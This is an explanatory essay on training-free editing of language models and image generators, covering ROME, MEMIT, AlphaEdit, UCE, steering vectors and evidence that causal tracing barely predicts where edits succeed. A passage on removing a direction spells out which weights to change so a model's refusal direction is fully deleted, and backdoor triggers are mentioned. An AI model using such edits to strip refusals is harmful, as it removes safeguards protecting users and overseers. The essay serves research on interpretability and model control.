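# Does mechanistic understanding make training-free model edits predictable?

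## What is a training-free edit, and what would it mean to predict one?

A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of arithmetic operations. The constants in those operations are called weights, and they are set by training. A training algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, which is given by the gradient. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the trained network computes, including which parts represent a fact or concept or produce a behaviour such as refusing a dangerous request. Someone who knew this might use that knowledge to change the network. A training-free edit is a change to a model's weights, or to its activations (the intermediate values it computes while running), that someone calculates directly, without gradient training of the weights.

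*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states the expectation behind such edits, which is that changing an internal feature should predictably change the model's behaviour if the feature is causal. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They write that finding a mechanism and confirming by experiment that it matters does not automatically give researchers reliable control of the behaviour. The two sources disagree partly because "predictable" can mean several things. Distinguishing these meanings requires some knowledge of the parts of the networks and the ways of changing them.

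### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers, the token's embedding) and sends it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each block adds its output to the stream:

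state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information from one position to another. An attention block has several heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position, then adds their contents to the current position in those proportions. In the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a head at the last word can bring over information about the Space Needle. The MLP processes each position separately. Its first matrix expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, the neurons, and its second matrix converts the neurons' activations back into a vector of the original size. Each neuron therefore has an output vector, which the MLP adds in proportion to the neuron's activation. Many researchers compare this to a lookup table, in which the first matrix detects a key (say, a landmark) and the second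 supplies the value (its properties).

The final state is the sum of the input embedding and everything the layers have added to it, so a researcher can delete or replace a single term. But the terms are not independent, because later heads and MLPs take the altered stream as input and their contributions change too. Transformers may also hold the same information in several places, as Barez and colleagues point out, and a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

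### The parts of an image generator

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, combines two networks. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and a denoising network starts from random noise and gradually removes it over many steps to produce an image. The prompt vectors enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers, which use them to update each region of the image. Each of these layers applies two matrices to the vectors. The key matrix helps determine which words affect which regions, and the value matrix determines what those words contribute.

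An editor can therefore change the text encoder, which runs before any picture exists, or the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) edited these matrices in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. One of their models, SD-XL, has 70 cross-attention layers, so choosing where to edit is far from trivial here too.

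### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are awkward units for editing because one neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Researchers have therefore turned to directions, which are combinations of many activations that together track one concept.

The simplest way to find a direction is to compare averages. A researcher collects prompts that make the model refuse and similar prompts that it answers, records the residual stream at one layer for both sets, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector, v. Steering means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs,

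h′ = h + αv

where h is the original activation and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour, and a variant removes whatever part of h lies along v.

Unlike this method, a sparse autoencoder does not need a concept chosen in advance. It is a separate network that takes an activation vector, rewrites it as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and reconstructs the original vector from that list. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many nonzero entries at once. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in the model's activation space, and researchers label it by looking at the texts on which it is most active. They can then turn the feature up or down and convert the list back into an activation. However, the reconstruction is only approximate, and the label is a hypothesis. The concepts that a sparse autoencoder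 recovers also depend on its training data, according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### Causal tracing

Localization is the search for the components on which a fact, concept or behaviour depends. The best-known procedure for facts is causal tracing. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it together with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an editing method that rewrites a single fact. Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on the same prompt, such as the earlier example "The Space Needle is in the city of", where the right continuation is "Seattle".

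In the clean run the model processes the prompt normally while the researcher stores every internal state, one for each token at each layer. In the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the Space Needle, which deprives the model of most of its information about the subject. The third run keeps the noise, but at one chosen token and layer the researcher overwrites the corrupted state with the clean one and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The effect of that state is

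tracing effect = p(Seattle, subject noised, one state restored) − p(Seattle, subject noised, nothing restored)

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report that the probability of "Seattle" for this prompt was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with the noise. If restoring a state raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.461, half of what the noise had removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of tracing effects across the network. Meng and colleagues used the peak of their average map, in the MLPs of the middle layers, to decide where ROME should edit.

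The map is coarser than it looks because each value for MLPs covers several neighbouring layers. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP's output generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten layers at a time. Hase and colleagues restored five by default. A high value means that a state contains enough information to bring the answer back while the subject is still corrupted, but other states may carry the fact too.

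Causal tracing is also a different intervention from a weight edit. Tracing restores an activation on one prompt to recover the model's old answer, while an edit changes how a component responds to every prompt and is supposed to produce a new answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns of a cruder version of the inference from tracing to editing, in which researchers show that they can read some information out of a model (an association) and infer that they can control it (the effect of an intervention). Tracing is better evidence than reading alone because it does intervene on the model, but it does not test the edit itself.

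### Ablation, weight changes and steering

Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero. Researchers can instead substitute the component's average output, or its output on another prompt, which keeps the inputs to later layers closer to normal. A weight change alters some of the numbers in a matrix and lasts until someone reverses it. Steering does not change the weights, so it has to be applied each time the model runs.

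These kinds overlap. Zeroing a head's output matrix is both an ablation and a weight change. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts steering vectors into weight changes in individual heads and neurons. The conversion matters for prediction because ordinary steering adds the same vector whatever the model is processing, while the contribution of a changed weight depends on the component's input and can stay small on unrelated text.

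The boundary of "training-free" is also unclear. ROME computes its weight change in closed form, by solving an equation once, but the equation needs a target, the vector that the edited layer should produce for the subject. ROME uses gradient optimization to find a vector that makes the new answer likely and changes the model's general description of the subject as little as possible. The search does not change the model's weights, so ROME still meets the definition. Sun and colleagues similarly class AlphaEdit, a later fact-editing method, as training-free and exclude fine-tuning, which is further gradient training on new examples. Edits that rely on a sparse autoencoder are a similar case, since gradient training produces the autoencoder but does not change the model under study.

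Concept erasure edits an image generator so that it no longer produces a given object, style or person. Many erasure methods fine-tune the generator, so they are not training-free. Their failures can still reveal which concepts share internal components, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone can predict the result of an edit calculated without training. The closed-form method that Basu and colleagues applied to key and value matrices is training-free.

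### Five things to predict

Suppose an editor wants a language model to place the Space Needle in Paris, the example Meng and colleagues use to illustrate ROME. The editor might first want to know which layer, head or neuron to edit for the best result, which localization seems designed to identify.

A prediction can also be about how strong the intended effect will be. Hase and colleagues measure this strength with a rewrite score, the rise in the probability of the new answer divided by the largest possible rise. If the edit raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98, or one half. For steering, the prediction is how far the behaviour will shift at a given α.

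Another measure is whether the edit spreads to cases that should change with it. Paraphrases are the easier test, and Hase and colleagues score them by the same formula with the relation reworded. Implied facts are a harder test. If an edit successfully moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model's outputs should also place it in France and have visitors arriving by Métro, although the edit specified neither.

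Side effects are changes outside the target. For factual edits, a natural check is to ask the model about similar subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks, whose locations should not change. Steering can have a wider range of side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) scored 67 behaviours after steering along one direction at a time. They make separate forecasts of how large a side effect is and whether steering amplifies or suppresses the behaviour. A safety team given only the size would know that refusals were about to change a lot, but not whether the model would refuse more or less.

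The last thing to predict is which inputs the edit will fail on. An editor may be able to predict that an edit will work on nine prompts in ten without knowing which ones will fail. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers identified a refusal feature in chat-formatted text, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Foreseeing that the format would matter would have been a prediction of this kind.

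### When a prediction counts

Researchers often support a claim of localization by editing the component they found and showing that the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that this does not show that edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization, that editing this component is necessary, or that it is the best option, since the same change might be possible elsewhere in the network. A successful edit is therefore weaker evidence that researchers can predict an edit's effects than it appears.

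A prediction has to be made before the edit, but researchers often find edits by trial and selection. To find a direction that controls refusal, for instance, they have tried candidate vectors from many layers and token positions and kept the one that performed best. This is a sensible way to get a working edit, and it shows that a good direction exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted which layer it would come from.

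The test also has to use cases that played no part in making the prediction, such as new facts, prompts or behaviours, and ideally a new model. With enough layers, strengths and metrics to choose from, some rule will fit any finished set of experiments. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's persistent problems.

Baselines matter most when judging whether understanding is what makes a prediction succeed. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. This rule requires no analysis of the particular fact, so a tracing map for the Space Needle is useful only if it leads to better edits than the rule does. The default itself came from tracing results averaged over many facts, so the comparison slightly understates what localization contributes, but it does isolate what analyzing the individual fact adds. For steering,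 the simple rule might be that similar directions have similar effects, or that some behaviours shift easily whatever one steers.

Lee and colleagues set a similar but more general requirement, that interpretability claims be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their view, a claim good enough for repairing a model needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for success or failure, and many current claims fall short.

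Ong and colleagues give an example of a proper test. They forecast the direction of side effects from the model's weights, the steering vector and text that the model produced without steering, then compare the forecasts with measured effects and with simpler rules. These forecasts come "before the edit" only in a limited sense, because the method accepts only steering vectors that someone has already tried and found to have their intended effect.

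## What does the formula of an edit guarantee?

Closed-form edits are the easiest to predict, because the equation that produces the new weights also determines part of their effect. Anyone with the equation can calculate what the edited layer will return for a given input before changing the model. That isn't enough to know what the model will then write or draw. How well the layer's output predicts the model's output depends on what each formula holds fixed.

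### ROME: a new entry in a memory

ROME edits W, the second matrix of an MLP. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which the list of neuron activations is a key, k, and the output Wk is the value stored under it. (These keys are unrelated to the key matrices in attention.) To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, an editor needs a key k\* that stands for the Space Needle, a value v\* that makes later layers favour "Paris", and a new matrix Ŵ for which Ŵk\* = v\*.

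Infinitely many matrices meet that condition. ROME picks the one that changes the values of other keys least, summed over a large sample of text. If the columns of K are the keys that occur in the sample (Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia), the problem is

minimize ‖ŴK − WK‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

Let Δ = Ŵ − W be the change in the weights. The standard method for minimizing under a constraint adds the constraint to the objective with a vector of unknown multipliers, Λ. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero then gives

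ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

C is the covariance of the keys (without subtracting their mean), a table of which neurons tend to be active together. Multiplying both sides by its inverse gives Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, and the condition Δk\* = v\* − Wk\* settles Λ:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. Multiplying C by a constant does not affect the change, because the constant cancels.

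The formula guarantees that k\* now returns exactly v\*. For all other keys, it guarantees only that the total squared change over the sample is as small as the constraint allows. Even when that total is small, the values returned for a few keys can change a lot.

### Calculating the leakage

The change to any particular key also follows from the formula. Applying Δ to a key k gives

Ŵk − Wk = (v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

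The edit therefore shifts every key's value along the same direction, from the Space Needle's old value to its new one, and only the fraction on the right differs between keys. The fraction is 1 at k = k\*. A key with a fraction of 0 keeps its old value, and a negative fraction shifts the value in the opposite direction.

In a memory with two neurons, let k\* = (1, 0), let another subject have the key k = (0.6, 0.8), and let v\* − Wk\* = (0, 2). If the two neurons are equally active and uncorrelated, so that C is the identity matrix, the fraction is 0.6 and the other subject's value moves by (0, 1.2). If the neurons instead tend to be active together, with C = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], then C⁻¹k\* is (4/3, −2/3), the fraction is (0.8 − 0.533)/(4/3) = 0.2, and the value moves by only (0, 0.4). Keys with both neurons active are common in this second memory, so the formula changes their values less.

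The example also shows why comparing raw keys predicts leakage poorly. The angle between k\* and k is the same in both cases, but the leak differs by a factor of three. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) found the same in real models in *Knowledge in Superposition*. They derived the leakage fraction and calculated it for every pair among 128 subjects, in eleven models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. After the correction by C, most pairs of keys were nearly perpendicular, so most fractions were near zero. The raw keys showed no such pattern.

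But the distribution had long tails in every layer of every model. In the first layer of GPT-J, the fraction between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00, so an edit there that made French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's. The fraction was also 1.00 between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge. It seems at least as likely that the overlap comes from how the names are written. The names in each pair end in the same characters, ROME takes its key from the last token of the name, and in the first layer that token carries little information from the tokens before it.

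Leakage is sometimes desirable. The editor wants the fraction to be near 1 when k comes from a rewording of the edited fact, and near 0 when it comes from another subject. The formula doesn't specify which keys belong to which group. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) also proves that, for rewordings, the edited memory returns a mixture of the old values and the new one, because the edit adds an entry without deleting the old ones.

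### The ridge edit of an image generator

In an image generator, the matrices to edit are the key and value matrices of cross-attention. TIME, an early method of this kind, changes what a model assumes when a prompt leaves something open. To make roses blue by default, the editor takes the vector c for "a pack of roses" and the vector c′ for "a pack of blue roses", and asks the new matrix W to treat the first as the old matrix W₀ treated the second. The target is v = W₀c′. With several such pairs, the objective is

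minimize Σ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ‖W − W₀‖²

This is ridge regression, an ordinary least-squares fit with a penalty on large changes. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

Σ(Wcᵢ − vᵢ)cᵢᵀ + λ(W − W₀) = 0

and collecting the terms that contain W gives the solution, where I is the identity matrix:

W = (Σvᵢcᵢᵀ + λW₀)(Σcᵢcᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

LocoEdit, the closed-form method of Basu and colleagues, solves the same problem, but only in the few layers that their localization method selects. Their printed solution is hard to use because it contains a target matrix that they never define. The derivation here gives the intended result, except that they write prompt vectors as rows.

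The penalty λ has two jobs. It makes the inverse exist, which would otherwise fail whenever there are fewer edited concepts than dimensions. It also sets a compromise between making the edit and leaving the matrix alone. With one edited concept, the output for any other prompt vector e moves by

(v − W₀c) × cᵀe / (cᵀc + λ)

With the earlier numbers, c = (1, 0), e = (0.6, 0.8), an intended change of (0, 2) and λ = 1, the ridge edit moves the edited concept by (0, 1) and the other concept by (0, 0.6). Unlike ROME, it does not reach its target exactly. A larger λ reduces both movements in the same proportion, so the other concept always moves 0.6 times as far as the edited one.

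This happens because the penalty protects every direction equally, whether or not any real prompt lies there. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) notes that an edit making doctors female might therefore change teachers too. Its method, UCE, lets the editor list concepts to preserve and adds a term ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖² for each one. In the solution, each preserved concept adds W₀cⱼcⱼᵀ to the first bracket and cⱼcⱼᵀ to the second. If the editor puts e on the list in the small example and keeps λ at 1, the leak falls from (0, 0.6) to about (0, 0.33), while the intended change falls only from (0, 1) to about (0, 0.90).

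UCE still only penalizes changes to the concepts the editor lists for preservation, so it doesn't guarantee that they stay the same, and the penalty doesn't cover unlisted concepts. The same equation can make different kinds of edits, depending on the target. Gandikota and colleagues map an artist's name to "art" to erase the artist's style, and map the word "nudity" to an empty prompt to suppress nudity. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE and LocoEdit as baselines, partly because they need no retraining.

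### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, inserts many facts at once and replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares compromise. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys, R holds the differences between their target and current values, and C₀ is the covariance of the keys to protect, the change is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Gandikota and colleagues show that this is the UCE solution with a preservation list long enough to cover most of the model's knowledge. For a single fact, the compromise alone does not help with leakage, because it scales down the edit and the leak together and leaves their ratio the same as in ROME.

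MEMIT adds distribution over layers by editing a run of neighbouring MLPs, each of which takes an equal share of the difference that remains, as *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes. To a first approximation, this replaces a single leakage fraction with an average over the edited layers. Two subjects whose keys coincide in one of five layers and are unrelated in the other four would share about a fifth of the change instead of all of it. This approximation ignores the effect of each edit on later layers. According to *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), MEMIT recomputes the keys and the remaining difference after every layer because each update shifts all later activations.

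AlphaEdit is designed to prevent any leakage to chosen keys. It multiplies the weight change Δ by a projection matrix P, which removes the directions that existing knowledge occupies. For each chosen key k, Pk = 0, so the change ΔPk is zero whatever Δ is. *SUIT* (2025) gives a form of the update that also accounts for the keys from earlier edits, so that new facts interfere less with those edits.

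This guarantee holds at the edited layer, but protecting one key can increase the change to others. Suppose the editor protects k = (0.6, 0.8) in the two-neuron memory and still requires k\* = (1, 0) to reach its target. The only solution changes the output for a key (k₁, k₂) by k₁ − 0.75k₂ times the intended change. This factor is 1 for k\* and 0 for the protected key, but 1.25 for an unprotected key such as (0.8, −0.6), whose output therefore changes more than the edited key's. Under ROME with C equal to the identity, the factor for that unprotected key would have been 0.8. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which leaves more room to avoid such conflicts, but a large sample of keys will also have some component in nearly every direction. The editor then has to treat weakly used directions as unused, which makes the protection approximate.

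### Removing a direction

Some edits aim to stop a layer from expressing a concept at all, so they have no new value to insert. If r is the direction of the concept, scaled to length one, the edit is

W′ = W − rrᵀW

For any input x, rᵀWx is the amount of r in the old output. The edit subtracts exactly that amount, and since rᵀr = 1,

rᵀW′x = rᵀWx − (rᵀr)rᵀWx = 0

With r = (0.6, 0.8) and an old output of (3, 2), the amount of r is 3.4 and the new output is (0.96, −0.72), which is perpendicular to r. This guarantee is broader than ROME's because it holds for every input, including untested ones. The side effect at the layer is equally easy to calculate, because each output moves by the amount of r it contained, whether or not that amount came from the concept.

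Many matrices write to the residual stream, so after an edit to one of them, the others can still put r back. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) lists what an editor has to change in a transformer: the token and position embeddings, the output matrices of attention and the MLPs, and any constants (biases) that these blocks add to their outputs. The stream is the sum of these contributions, so once none of them contains r, the stream cannot contain it. The weight change is then equivalent to deleting r from the activations at every step while the model runs.

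Even this complete version covers only one direction. A model may represent the same concept along others, so *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which deals with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off), builds four perpendicular refusal directions in each layer. Zero may also be the wrong target for the amount of r, because if activations on ordinary text normally contain a good deal of r, zero is abnormal. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out more generally that nothing ensures the altered activation is meaningful, and reports that directional removal made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

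### From the edited layer to the model's output

These guarantees all concern the output of a linear operation, but the layers that follow are nonlinear. Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs the amount by which some number in the stream exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. On a prompt where that number is 0.5, a leak of 0.4 leaves the output at 0, while a leak of 1.2 raises it to 0.7. On a prompt where the number starts at 0.9, a leak of 0.4 is enough to activate the neuron. A shifted vector can also change which positions later attention heads read from. The leakage fraction can therefore rank the subjects most at risk from an edit, but it is not enough by itself to predict which subjects' answers will change.

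ROME accounts for the later layers only when producing the intended effect. It searches for v\* by running the whole model, so the choice of v\* depends on how the nonlinear layers respond. ROME does not run this check for other subjects. The formula limits how far their values move at the edited layer, but even a small movement there may not be harmless.

UCE's formula gives the edited weights but doesn't predict the images they will produce, as its procedure for reducing gender bias shows. To make Stable Diffusion draw men and women equally often for a prompt such as "doctor", UCE adds multiples of the vectors for "male" and "female" to the target. No equation gives the right multiples, so Gandikota and colleagues generate images with the current weights, have a classifier count the men and women, adjust the multiples and solve for the weights again, repeating this until the ratio is within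 5 percentage points of the goal. In the final evaluation, the average deviation over the professions was 0.22, down from 0.67 in the original model but still equivalent to a split of 61 to 39.

Another weakness is that the guarantee applies to k\*, which is not quite the key of any real prompt. The neuron activations at "Needle" depend on the words before it, so Meng and colleagues average them over 50 short random prefixes to get k\*. If the actual key differs from k\* by d, the layer returns v\* plus Wd plus a leakage term. The result is close to v\* only if these two additions are small, which depends on W and C as well as d.

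The derivation of ROME's formula was sound, but the published code did not follow it. The code used the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. The denominator of Λ is then not guaranteed to be positive and can fall near zero, which makes the update enormous. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) examined single edits that had wrecked models, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. In one model, the worst edit raised perplexity from about 69 to 26,085. When the same key was used throughout, the worst result on those cases was 70.7. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) traced the disabling edits to the same mismatch and found that consistent keys made the updates smaller by orders of magnitude.

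Information can also bypass the edited entry. Meng and colleagues report that ROME's edits work in one direction, so changing the completion of "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change the completion of "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The second prompt never produces the key for the Space Needle. The last token of a name is also not always the most important one. In their causal traces, the model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered depended on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric", where ROME would normally take its key. Basu and colleagues found a similar problem in DeepFloyd, an image generator whose text encoder spreads a concept over tokens that come after its name. LocoEdit changed the response to the last token of the name, as its formula requires, but the concept still reached the image through the later tokens.

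## Does knowing where a language model stores a fact show where to edit it?

The editor chooses which layer to edit, and ROME's formula gives the new weights for it. The default layer comes from the peak of the average tracing map, which is in early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. Edits there work, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 of GPT-J. This looks like a successful prediction, since editing the location that tracing identified changed the fact.

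But a match between averages is weak evidence about individual facts. Meng and colleagues compared the average tracing effect at each layer with the average success of edits there. When Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J one by one, the effect for many of them peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, where ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to those facts should work poorly at layer 6 and better at the layer where each fact's tracing effect peaks.

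### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

The 652 facts come from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of short factual prompts, each paired with a false answer for the editor to insert. Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of the dataset and kept the facts that GPT-J completed correctly, roughly one in three. They used ROME to edit each fact separately at nine of the model's 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28) and scored each edit. For the tracing effect at each of these layers, they took the highest value over all tokens, as a share of the probability that the noise had removed.

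Besides the rewrite and paraphrase scores, they used a neighbourhood score, which measures side effects on a similar subject with the same true answer. For an edit to the country of Paris, the neighbour might be Marseille. If p is the probability of the false answer for Marseille before the edit and p′ the probability afterwards, then

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p′ − p| / max(p, 1 − p)

The denominator is the largest change possible, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.28 gives 1 − 0.18/0.90, or 0.8.

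At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace at that layer were slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict rewrite scores from the choice of layer and the tracing effect. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the explained variance by only 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%.

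Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of them. In this group, the layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance, and adding the trace raised this to 92.9%.

### Four altered tasks

The missing link might also come from a mismatch between the two interventions, since tracing promotes the true answer for a noised subject and the edit promotes a false answer for the subject without noise. Hase and colleagues therefore designed four other editing tasks that remove some of these differences. In their example, the default task, error injection, makes the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

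They ran every task with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. The last four columns below show how much more of the variance in the rewrite score, in percentage points, the tracing effect explained beyond the choice of layer.

| Task | Subject | Goal of the edit | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning, 1 layer | Fine-tuning, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | normal | make "Sweden" more likely | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
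| Tracing reversal | normal | make the output for the noised subject more likely | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | normal | make "Spain" less likely | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | normal | make "Spain" more likely | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | noised | make "Spain" more likely | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Only fact forcing restored a noticeable link. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noised subject, after ruling out two other explanations. The choice of answer cannot be the cause, because the trace added little whether the edit promoted "Sweden", "Spain" or the output for the noised subject. Whether the edit raised or lowered the probability also mattered little, since amplification and erasure gave similar results. A plausible reason the noised subject matters is that noise removes information the model needs, so the edit has to supply it, as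 restoring a clean state does in tracing, whereas with a normal subject the edit has to override information that is already there.

Even this link is small. Hase and colleagues found that always editing the same early or middle layer still works better than using the trace to choose one. The link is also mostly confined to fine-tuning, and it nearly disappears for ROME and MEMIT, the two training-free methods in the comparison. Fact forcing also has little practical use, because few people who edit a model need it to answer correctly when the subject's name is unreadable.

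### Was there enough variation to explain?

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tried except the last. When nearly every edit succeeds, no predictor can separate good edits from bad ones, so we would expect a correlation near zero even if tracing were informative.

This ceiling also changes what the 94.7% means. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 in the rewrite scores. Eight layers with scores near 1 and one with scores near 0 would give almost exactly that. So the choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because edits at layer 28 fail. That failure can be predicted without a tracing map. ROME places its new value at the last token of the subject, and only attention can carry it from there to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Layer 28 is the last layer, so no attention block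 comes after its MLP, and the new value cannot reach the end of the prompt unless the prompt ends with the subject.

The objection weakens the evidence from the headline numbers, but the appendices include outcomes for which the layer explained less of the variance, leaving tracing more room to help. For the paraphrase score of ROME edits, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the trace raised this to 30.3%. For the average of the three scores, the figures were 62.0% and 62.9%. Even together, the layer and the trace explained only 1.5% of the variance in the neighbourhood score, up from 1.1% for the layer alone. With fine-tuning of a single layer, the layer explained 75.6% of the variance in rewrite scores, compared with 94.7% for ROME, and tracing still added only 0.2 percentage points.

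The result also held in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, where tracing added at most about two points, with the largest gain again for fact forcing. On ZSRE, a dataset of questions, the tracing effect alone explained 4.2% of the variance in rewrite scores, while the layer explained 79.5%. Hase and colleagues also tried ablation in place of causal tracing. They zeroed MLP outputs and measured how much the answer's probability fell. These effects also had near-zero correlations with edit success.

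Some of the small gains are statistically reliable, including the 2.4 points for paraphrases. But they don't support a rule of editing where the trace is strongest, because the relationship in the regression can differ between layers and even reverse. For the average of the three scores, a stronger trace went with somewhat worse edits at most layers. The ceiling is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact size of the original result, but not its direction. A more serious limit is that Hase and colleagues tested simple facts in only two models, and they caution that larger ones may behave differently.

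### Where information is and where to change it

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact is a different problem from editing it. Tracing measures where the model's activations carry the fact while it processes a prompt, whereas an edit needs a place where a change will alter the answer, and many places may work. Layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so a large enough change at one layer might override the contributions of five or ten layers before or after it. They summarize this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so layers are not interchangeable, and it is unclear why the place where a fact enters the stream should matter so little.

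If they are right, editing layer 18 would probably work for a fact whose trace peaks there, but so would editing layer 6.

Hase and colleagues concede that tracing helped with coarser choices. It pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME performs better on average than at other tokens. Tracing only partly guided the choice of component type, because both attention and MLPs can have large tracing effects, and editing experiments were needed to show that MLPs were the better target. The evidence on token position is an average over facts, and they say that a fact-by-fact regression would be stronger.

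The best layer to edit also depends on which outcome is measured. Meng and colleagues use the term essence drift for an edit that changes what the model takes a subject to be, as when changing an island's location makes the model treat it as a university campus. To estimate drift, Hase and colleagues had the original model write short descriptions of each subject and measured how much less likely those descriptions became after the edit. Editing later layers caused less drift, but the other scores were mostly better when earlier layers were edited. Knowing where the fact is stored doesn't show how to weigh drift against the other scores.

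### Choosing a layer by trial or by gradient

A more direct test of localization measures how much an editor could gain by choosing the best layer for each fact. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) ran this test on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*. They edited every fact at every layer, using the version of ROME with consistent keys, and recorded the best result for each fact. They then compared these results with those of the "golden layer", the single layer that worked best across a whole dataset.

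The differences were mostly small. On CounterFact, the best layer for each fact gave a rewrite accuracy of 100% in GPT-2 XL, and the golden layer gave 98.7%. In Gemma3-12B both gave 100%. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, where the golden layer reached 82.6% in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma3-12B, compared with 89.0% and 93.0% for the best layer per fact. Finding the best layer for a fact requires trying every layer, so no localization method could have beaten those scores. Perfect knowledge of where to edit each fact would therefore have added six to eight points over the golden layer. Choosing layers by causal tracing gave 68.9% and 68.2%, well below the single fixed layer. The ceiling objection is weak here, because the scores leave ample room for a good predictor to do better.

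Datta and colleagues chose the golden layer in this comparison using the test facts, which biases the results in its favor. However, they found that a layer chosen on a separate set of facts usually works well on new ones. A layer chosen for one model does not carry over to another, so each new model needs its own search.

Datta and colleagues propose Layer Gradient Analysis to avoid the search. For a sample of facts, it computes gradients for the old answer and the desired new one, and uses them to estimate how strongly each layer connects the two. It averages these estimates over the sample and picks a layer without making any edits. They report that this leads to better edits than causal tracing or SaLEM, an earlier gradient-based method. This makes sense because a gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change, which is closer to what an editor needs to know than where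 the information is. The method predicts where to edit without requiring an account of how the model stores the fact.

### Localizing the lookup

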